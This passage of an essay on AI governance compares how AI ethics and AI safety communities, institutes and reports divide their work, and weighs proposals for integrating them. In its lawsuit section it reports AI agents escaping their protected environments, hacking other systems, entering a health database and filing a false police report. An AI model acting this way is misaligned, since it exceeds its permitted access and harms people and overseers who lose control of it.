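On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he wrote in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the founding plan,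 though perhaps the staff had never spent much time on bias.

Kyle (2025) gave fuller reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the public expected such an institute to concentrate on them. His department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its AI assurance work and a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

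This division of labour can be sensible, since handling secret material about weapons requires different training from studying hiring software. But AI companies let the institute test their models before release, and a team working on bias elsewhere may not get the same access. Suppose the company behind the hospital's triage agent submits its next model. The institute can find out whether the model would help somebody make a nerve agent. But if the model rates women's chest pain as less urgent than men's, researchers may discover this only after hospitals have started using it.

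Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, doubted that anyone would pick up the dropped work. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms, in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle's plan relied on his own department, which a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished in July 2026. The AI Security Institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

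The institute still studies some of AI's effects on society. Its researchers found that training chatbots to be politically persuasive made them less accurate, and that nearly one in ten people in Britain used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. Ethics and long-term risk researchers still share a concern about manipulation.

The American AI Safety Institute, also founded in November 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". In October 2026 the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. The international network of these institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name.

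India's institute, announced in January 2025, has a broader remit and is supposed to support research that reflects the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity. Before setting it up, officials consulted Access Now, the digital rights group that had resigned from the Partnership on AI.

### More kinds of expert, fewer kinds of harm

The International AI Safety Report also grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, chairs it, and about 30 governments nominate advisers, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, covered many of the ethics community's subjects alongside loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, covered far fewer:

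| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 8 pages | No section |
| Environment, privacy and copyright | 21 pages | No sections |
| Labour market | 9 pages | 5 pages |
| Loss of control | 10 pages | 8 pages |
| Human autonomy, such as over-reliance on AI | No section | 7 pages |

The page counts are approximate, and the two editions have different layouts.

The 2025 section on bias was substantial. It traced bias from the collection of data through to feedback from users, and discussed mathematical results suggesting that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. The hospital shows why. Suppose that 40 out of 100 older patients need urgent care, and 10 out of 100 younger ones. The triage agent catches 80 per cent of the urgent cases in each group and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest, so its error rates are equal:

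| | Flagged as urgent | Correctly flagged | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 38 | 32 | 84% |
| Younger patients | 17 | 8 | 47% |

An urgent rating is much more reliable for an older patient than for a younger one. The hospital could make the ratings equally reliable, but then the error rates would differ between the two groups. Better engineering could reduce the errors, but somebody would still have to choose which kind of equality matters more, and a public body could reasonably make that choice.

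Bengio and colleagues explain that they consulted widely before limiting the second edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities, where a careful review of uncertain evidence would be most useful. They left broader concerns to other bodies, including a new scientific panel at the United Nations. This is a fair reason to narrow a report, but they didn't apply it consistently. For example, they kept a section on AI-generated content while acknowledging that there is now robust evidence of its harms. Favouring uncertain risks also works against ethics researchers, who have spent years documenting the risks they study.

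The change does not seem to reflect hostility towards ethics researchers or engineers. Carina Prunkl, who had argued against dividing research into near-term and long-term, was one of the second edition's two lead writers. Shalaleh Rismani, who led the studies of STPA, was a core writer, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh joined the writing group. John McDermid of York was a senior adviser to both editions. Roel Dobbe, who had criticised the first edition's definitions, informally reviewed the second.

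Some people who worked on the dropped subjects did leave. Deborah Raji, whose work had challenged the premises of safety research, and Emma Strubell, known for measuring the energy that AI models use, wrote for the first edition but not the second. Raji's part in the first edition shows that a critic of safety research can write a report with people who take extinction seriously, at least when the report covers both groups' subjects.

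Safety engineering has a small place in the second edition. The edition's table of 14 methods for analysing risk includes system safety analysis, such as STPA, and safety cases. The table explains what each method is for but doesn't rank them, so an official couldn't tell from it when to ask for a hazard analysis instead of another benchmark. The chapter on assessing risk in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on the website of Singapore's institute, also covers system safety only briefly. It puts the subject alongside effects on society and loss of control but gives it a page at most.

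The United Nations panel covers a broader range of subjects. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the 40-member panel, as they explained at a United Nations briefing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) presents its first findings on security, the economy, human rights, democracy and child safety. Governments now have one report on emerging risks and this broader one, and Bengio helps lead both.

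### UNESCO's principles and Europe's code

Two other official texts show the trade-off between covering every issue and imposing requirements. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | UNESCO Recommendation | EU code of practice |
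|---|---|---|
| Bias | Fairness and non-discrimination is a basic principle | Makers of the most powerful models must consider it when looking for further risks |
| Labour | One of the areas for government policy | No chapter |
| Loss of control | People should stay responsible, and machines should not make life-and-death decisions | One of four risks that makers of the most powerful models must always assess |
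| System safety | Governments should assess effects throughout a system's life | Makers of the most powerful models must work out how harm could happen, and keep monitoring |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with the law |

UNESCO's text covers more of the four communities' concerns than the code does, but a developer could agree with all of it without running any new tests. The code is more demanding. The other three risks it requires developers to address are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also has a chapter on copyright, which partly answers the complaint in *Stochastic Parrots* about companies taking data without permission. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

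Of these texts, the code comes closest to a shared decision, because it puts demands from more than one community into rules that affect what companies do. But the demands don't have equal weight. Every company that follows the safety chapter has to assess loss of control, but it has to assess discrimination only if it decides that its model could cause it on a large scale.

Even the vocabulary can mislead an official who reads both the code and the safety report. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for the effects of AI spreading through society, such as lost jobs. They point out that in EU law the term means large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A company can therefore assess its "systemic risks" in Europe without covering job losses.

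### Campaigning together

People from different fields can often agree on policy while disagreeing about the science. *Silo Busting in AI Research* (Davey, 2016) describes two workshops that the ethicist Wendell Wallach ran that year with Stuart Russell and others. At the first, nearly everyone agreed to work on a pilot project for the international governance of AI. At the second, participants split between those who thought they could soon align machines with human values and those who doubted that anyone could.

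The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, relies on the same kind of agreement. It calls for much more than the pause letter did, but it is only one sentence long and has no citations that anyone could object to. Its signatories include Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. On its website, the institute advertised a "stunningly broad coalition" of AI researchers, faith leaders, business pioneers, policymakers, national security staff and actors.

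That is a political coalition more than a scholarly one. The best-known researchers on the list came from machine learning and safety, and none of the signatories who made headlines had written *Stochastic Parrots*. The researchers who wrote that paper organised a reply to the pause letter, but there seems to have been no similar reply to the call for a ban. This doesn't show approval, because a researcher who thinks that superintelligence is mostly a marketing term could see the ban as harmless to the companies, since it would leave their present products alone.

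The lawsuit of November 2026 does concern present products. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. They also say they have had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threat.

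Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) starts with incidents that have already happened. In July, hundreds of AI agents escaped from their protected environments inside OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. Other agents tried to break into a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs then quote the executives, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and comment that the companies "are not wrong".

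Gebru and her co-authors had thought that talk of powerful digital minds let companies avoid responsibility, but the plaintiffs treat the same talk as an admission by the people responsible. The incidents also weaken the distinction between present harm and future catastrophe. When an agent enters a health database without permission, a consumer lawyer sees an intrusion that already has victims, and a long-term risk researcher sees an early case of people losing control of AI.

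The coalition's interests are nevertheless broader than the complaint's main concerns. Public Citizen also campaigns on privacy, workers' rights and the climate, while the complaint opens with cyberattacks, biological weapons and extinction. The remedy may partly explain this emphasis. A court could plausibly halt development in response to a risk of catastrophe, but the usual response to a triage agent that underrates women's pain would be to fix or withdraw it. None of the four plaintiffs is an ethics research group, and it isn't clear whether ethics researchers support the suit. The suit is only a few weeks old, so it isn't yet known whether a judge will accept both kinds of evidence.

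### Can shared decisions come before shared research?

Shared decisions can come before the research fields integrate, because the people making them only have to agree on what to do. A consumer lawyer and someone who fears extinction can ask for the same injunction for different reasons. Officials can put copyright and loss of control in one code even if no researcher has connected them.

But such arrangements are easy to undo. The British institute's founders listed bias and loss of control as separate subjects for testing, so Kyle could remove bias and keep loss of control. Removing bias would have been harder if a single test had covered both, because it would have spoiled the evidence on security. The International AI Safety Report has a similar weakness. It had sections on both subjects, but Kyle cited its warning about dangers from "the models themselves" in the same letter that excluded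 bias.

A lack of joint research also limits the rules officials can write. For example, the filter that protects the triage agent from manipulation also rejects some genuine patients. A regulator could require the developer to prevent misuse and the hospital to treat patients equally. But she couldn't set a sensible limit on how many genuine patients the filter may reject, because researchers have rarely measured how the two kinds of safeguard affect each other. Her government could pay for that measurement. The British institute already tests the safeguards on frontier models, and could also record which harmless requests they block and who is likely to make them.

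## Should the communities integrate further?

The communities should work together wherever one group's remedy changes another group's problem. The case for merging them is much weaker, and no group needs to adopt another's philosophy. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish bridging problems from bridging communities or worldviews. They argue only for the first, and say the other two may be neither feasible nor desirable. Since 2018, people who have called for reconciliation have often wanted to join different things.

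### Proposals for reconciliation

An early proposal, Baum's (2018) *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and pointed out that both included people who cared about AI's effects on society. Baum wanted those people to unite as "societalists" against "intellectualists", who build AI for its own sake. The societalists could persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, do technical research that makes any system safer, and press for policies that would still make sense as the technology changed.

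Baum advised starting with near-term issues, because AI researchers and officials already took them seriously. Some people recruited this way might later care about future generations too. An ethics researcher could fairly object that this treats present harms partly as a recruiting tool for the futurists. The intellectualists are also hard to find now, since the leading AI companies all say they work to benefit society.

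In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that each side had selfish reasons to read the other's work, though they didn't call for a new alliance. Long-term researchers should care about policies and collaborations that begin now, because these could shape what happens when AI is far more capable. People working on immediate problems could use the long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency plans.

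A year later, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, blamed part of the conflict on the labels. They found that "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four choices about what to study:

- **Capabilities:** today's systems, or much more advanced ones
- **Impacts:** effects on society now, or far in the future
- **Certainty:** problems we understand well, or speculative ones
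- **Extremity:** harms of every size, or mainly the largest

A hospital's triage agent shows why it helps to separate when a system exists from how long its effects last. The agent is a present-day system, but its effects could last for decades if hospitals stop teaching nurses to triage. Neither "near-term" nor "long-term" covers that problem, and Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting such cases. They also gave an example of people talking past each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon.

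Clearer labels would prevent that kind of mistake, but they don't help people who understand each other and still disagree. For them, the most useful proposal is the "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such agreements suit cases where a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute won't end soon. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommended them for AI and suggested starting with military AI, disinformation and rules for publishing risky research.

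They supported the idea with historical examples. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between two nanotechnology researchers reduced their field to a pair of caricatures. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. A few chosen cases can't show that unity caused the success, but Europe's code for general-purpose AI and the lawsuit of November 2026 suggest that people can act together without a shared theory.

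Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, want the two sides to keep arguing about the risks, but using ordinary risk management. They would place each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. In their tentative grid, extinction is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely but has a lower overall impact. They compare managing both kinds of risk to running a chemical company, where managers have to prevent spills this year while preparing for changes that threaten the whole business.

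The comparison also reveals a weakness, because AI research has no equivalent of a company board that can end the argument. Sætra and Danaher admit that some critics regard drawing the grid as a political act. Someone who thinks talk of extinction serves a sinister ideology is unlikely to discuss where extinction belongs on the grid.

### Are there really two sides?

All these proposals assume that there are two camps. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, think this assumption is a mistake. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether companies should release their models openly, and how far anyone can steer a technology. Someone's answer to one of these questions doesn't reliably predict their answers to the others. The two camps also leave out security specialists, regulators, open-source developers, and people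 who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and safety engineers don't fit either stereotype.

The names "safety" and "ethics" are also misleading. Effective altruism and longtermism are ethical views, so "ethics" is an odd name for the side that opposes them. Someone the police wrongly arrest because of a biased system would probably call that a safety problem.

Bristow and colleagues worry that people will come to fit the stereotypes about them. When every opinion is associated with a group, it is harder to admit that the other group is right about something. They therefore ask researchers to be "surprising validators", who say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. The subject was sensitive enough that they withheld some references and did not name the people who commented on drafts.

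Bristow and colleagues are right about the people, since many authors in Roytburg and Miller's network use the vocabulary of both fields. But they also accept that many of the disputes depend on how likely we are to build AI that nobody can control, which is a factual question. Someone who thinks this almost impossible will naturally see money spent on preventing it as wasted. The escape of AI agents from their protected environments in July 2026 should have changed some minds about that, though it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

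### Sociotechnical safety and the problem of power

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, proposed a broader kind of safety research in the journal *Science* in 2023. In the part of their article reproduced in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, they observed that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They concluded that "only a sociotechnical approach", which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

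"Only" is too strong, because studying a hospital won't reveal whether its model is hiding an ability. But the approach does lead to practical advice that a hospital could follow without knowing how its triage model works. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends senior jobs for safety staff, rewards for employees who habitually find fault, and honest reviews after near misses.

The programme has attracted people with varied backgrounds. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) lists among its authors Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, and Luke Thorburn, who co-wrote the paper on the false binary. But the term is vague. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh couldn't tell what it covered in practice or how it differed from other safety research.

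Deogin (2023) made a more political proposal in *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post written for effective altruists. Deogin argued that both communities face the same opponent, a few AI companies that cause present and future harms because they make decisions for everyone else without oversight. On this view, it hardly matters whether the companies' models are crude text predictors or nearly superintelligent. Deogin called on the two communities to unite to slow the companies down through the courts, the press and new laws.

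This works well as an argument for regulation. Lawfare, a legal publication, carried a similar argument that serious harms of both kinds require oversight at every stage, from design to later changes in a released model. The argument here works less well for stopping AI research, because the case for stopping depends heavily on the size of the danger. If the worst that a model can do is treat some patients unfairly, a government should make the company fix it and let the other patients benefit. Taking power away from companies wouldn't solve the technical problem either, since a publicly owned laboratory could also lose control of a model.

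Some long-term risk researchers would welcome such a coalition. *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, promises to work with people who have other concerns, much as the West worked with the Soviet bloc to reduce the danger of nuclear war. Ethics researchers may be harder to recruit. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, the need for public oversight comes up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that try to bridge the fields, but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that do. It also comes up in seven of the 26 ethics papers that attack the safety field, so several of the ethics researchers who care about oversight are currently arguing with the researchers they would be joining.

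### The case against integration

**Separate groups catch different mistakes.** Suppose an ethics team and a safety team each miss 30 per cent of the serious faults in a triage agent. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9 per cent of the faults (0.3 × 0.3). If years of working together had taught them to overlook the same things, that figure could rise towards 30 per cent. Their biases may also be opposite. Wendell Wallach, who ran workshops for both groups in 2016, told Davey that philosophers and social scientists tend to overstate the difficulty of giving machines human values, while computer scientists understate it.

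But the hospital gets the 9 per cent only if somebody reads both reports, and most papers in each field never discuss the other. The teams' mistakes probably aren't independent even now, because both test the same few models, often with the same benchmarks. They could keep most of the benefit by working separately and then exchanging results. That benefit is a reason not to merge the teams, but it doesn't justify ignoring each other's work.

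**The better-funded field may redefine the terms the two share.** Long-term safety research has a major donor in Coefficient Giving, and ethics research has no obvious equivalent. In a joint institute, the people who bring the funding will probably decide what "safety" means. The word's meaning has already shifted in American policy. Tech Policy Press contrasts the White House's 2022 blueprint for AI rights, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a later California bill that focused on catastrophes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that one group can mention the other's concerns as cover without changing its own work.

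The best reply is that staying apart hasn't protected the ethics community. Britain's institute dropped bias from its work although the communities had hardly merged. Partners can also agree terms in advance, such as separate budgets and each side's right to publish what it likes. NHS Digital could add requirements about discrimination to York's engineering method because it was writing guidance for its own suppliers. An ethics group that depends on its partner's grant has much less power to insist on its concerns. This dependence seems the most serious objection to merging, and nobody has fully answered it.

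**Agreement can hide a conflict.** Everyone on a hospital committee can support a triage agent that is "safe and fair". They may not discover that they disagree until someone asks how many genuine patients a security filter may turn away. Stix and Maas saw this danger in their own proposal. An agreement on "responsible AI development" would commit nobody to anything, and could discourage people from discussing what they thought. Even a concrete agreement could break down without warning when circumstances changed, because its members had never examined why they agreed. An early deal might also end a conversation that would have led everyone to a better policy.

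Their remedy is to agree on something specific, such as a certificate that requires named tests. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes formal channels for dissent before, during and after a group commits itself to particular values. A joint report could print a minority opinion, as courts do, and specify whether the minority disputes a fact or a value. That would make it harder for a minister to cite the report as if everyone had agreed.

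**Specialists may work faster.** A researcher who traces circuits inside a model doesn't need to know about data labellers' working conditions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that ignoring the other field lets people avoid divisive debates, concentrate on technical goals and keep their funding out of politics. Models change every few months, so a year is a long time to spend learning a colleague's vocabulary.

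However, specialists can also waste time by reinventing an existing method, or by building a filter in two months and later finding that it blocks genuine patients. This argument applies only to work that affects the other group's problem, which most papers don't. Dividing the work is sensible for the rest, so the fact that many papers ignore the other field isn't in itself a failure. Roytburg and Miller call greater integration "both necessary and feasible", but their network measures only how often people write together, so it can't establish what they would gain by doing it more.

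### Which kind of integration?

The objections don't count equally against everything that people call integration:

| Objection | Shared problems | Merged communities | A common worldview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups catch different mistakes | Weak, if they work separately first | Strong | Strong |
| The richer partner takes over | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Agreement hides conflict | Weak, if the agreement is specific | Moderate | Strong |
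| Specialists work faster | Strong, except where remedies interact | Moderate | Weak |

The best way to integrate further is to work on shared problems, provided that researchers choose ones where the communities' remedies interact. This doesn't require a large organisation. Two separately funded teams could test the same filter, one measuring the attacks it stops and the other the patients it rejects, and publish the results together.

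The communities need some contact, or nobody would know which problems they share. A conference or a joint doctoral student can provide this contact without a merger. Baum's societalists would need more than contact, because they would have to see themselves as one faction. Stix and Maas's proposal requires the least agreement about philosophy, and they say outright that the communities shouldn't fully merge, because variety is generally good for a science.

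The communities would gain little from trying to merge their worldviews. Bristow and colleagues describe researchers focused on long-term risks as mainly utilitarian, meaning they try to help the greatest number of people, including those not yet born. Ethics researchers tend to prioritize people who are already badly off. Philosophers have long debated this disagreement, and workshops on AI are unlikely to resolve it.

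### Should a company release its model's weights?

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run and change the model. Suppose a company has built a very good general-purpose model and is deciding whether to publish its weights.

With open weights, a public hospital that uses the model for triage could keep patients' records on its own computers, adapt the model to local languages, and keep using it if the company raised its prices or lost interest in hospitals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote Kapoor and colleagues, who think open weights are probably essential protection against a company changing its strategy. But open weights would also let someone else remove the model's safeguards and ask it for help with a biological weapon. The company couldn't cut that person off or recall the copies.

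An ethics researcher might write a report about the hospital, and a safety researcher one about the weapon. Working together, they would notice that the choice isn't simply between open and closed. Whittlestone and Ovadya, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also quote, point out that a developer can vary what it releases, when, and to whom:

| Release | What the hospital gets | Who can stop misuse |
|---|---|---|
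| Company's own service only | Use of the model on the company's terms | The company, by blocking users |
| Weights for approved hospitals and researchers | Its own copy | The company, by refusing access, until a copy leaks |
| Weights for everyone after a year | Its own copy, later | Nobody once they are out, but others have had time to prepare |
| Weights for everyone now | Its own copy at once | Nobody |

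They could also check each other's assumptions. Open weights may spread power less widely than their supporters hope, because many hospitals can't afford the computers. Varshney likewise warns that open access can still be "colonial" if using it costs too much. Approving hospitals one by one may prevent some misuse, but it also gives the company power over who gets approved. Only the extra danger from this release matters, so withholding the model achieves little if criminals can already get an equally capable one elsewhere.

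A joint team could then work out how large the extra danger would have to be to outweigh the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open weights would save 200 patients a year in hospitals that couldn't otherwise use the model. Suppose also that they would slightly raise the chance of an attack that kills a million people. The expected deaths are equal when:

extra yearly chance of an attack = 200 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 5,000

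This is useful because the team then knows what to investigate. The company should withhold the weights if the extra chance is clearly nearer one in 100, but the patients have the stronger claim if it is clearly nearer one in a million. Nobody can yet measure such a small chance with much confidence, so the team's estimate may be a range that includes both figures.

Even an exact figure wouldn't settle the matter. One member of the team might count every expected death equally, while another might refuse to let identifiable poor patients die to avoid a remote risk to everyone else. The calculation also leaves out power. A country whose hospitals all depend on one foreign company has lost some power even if no patient dies, and there is no agreed way to convert that loss into deaths. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the central disagreement here is over how much centralised control of AI is justified,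 which is partly a political question.

The team also can't decide who should make the choice. If the company decides alone, it either leaves the hospitals dependent or exposes people to a risk of attack that they never agreed to. A regulator could decide instead, and would at least have to answer to the public. The regulator might reasonably prefer to wait when the evidence is poor, since the company can publish the weights next year but can't take them back once they are out. By the team's own estimate, though, 200 more people would die for each year of waiting.
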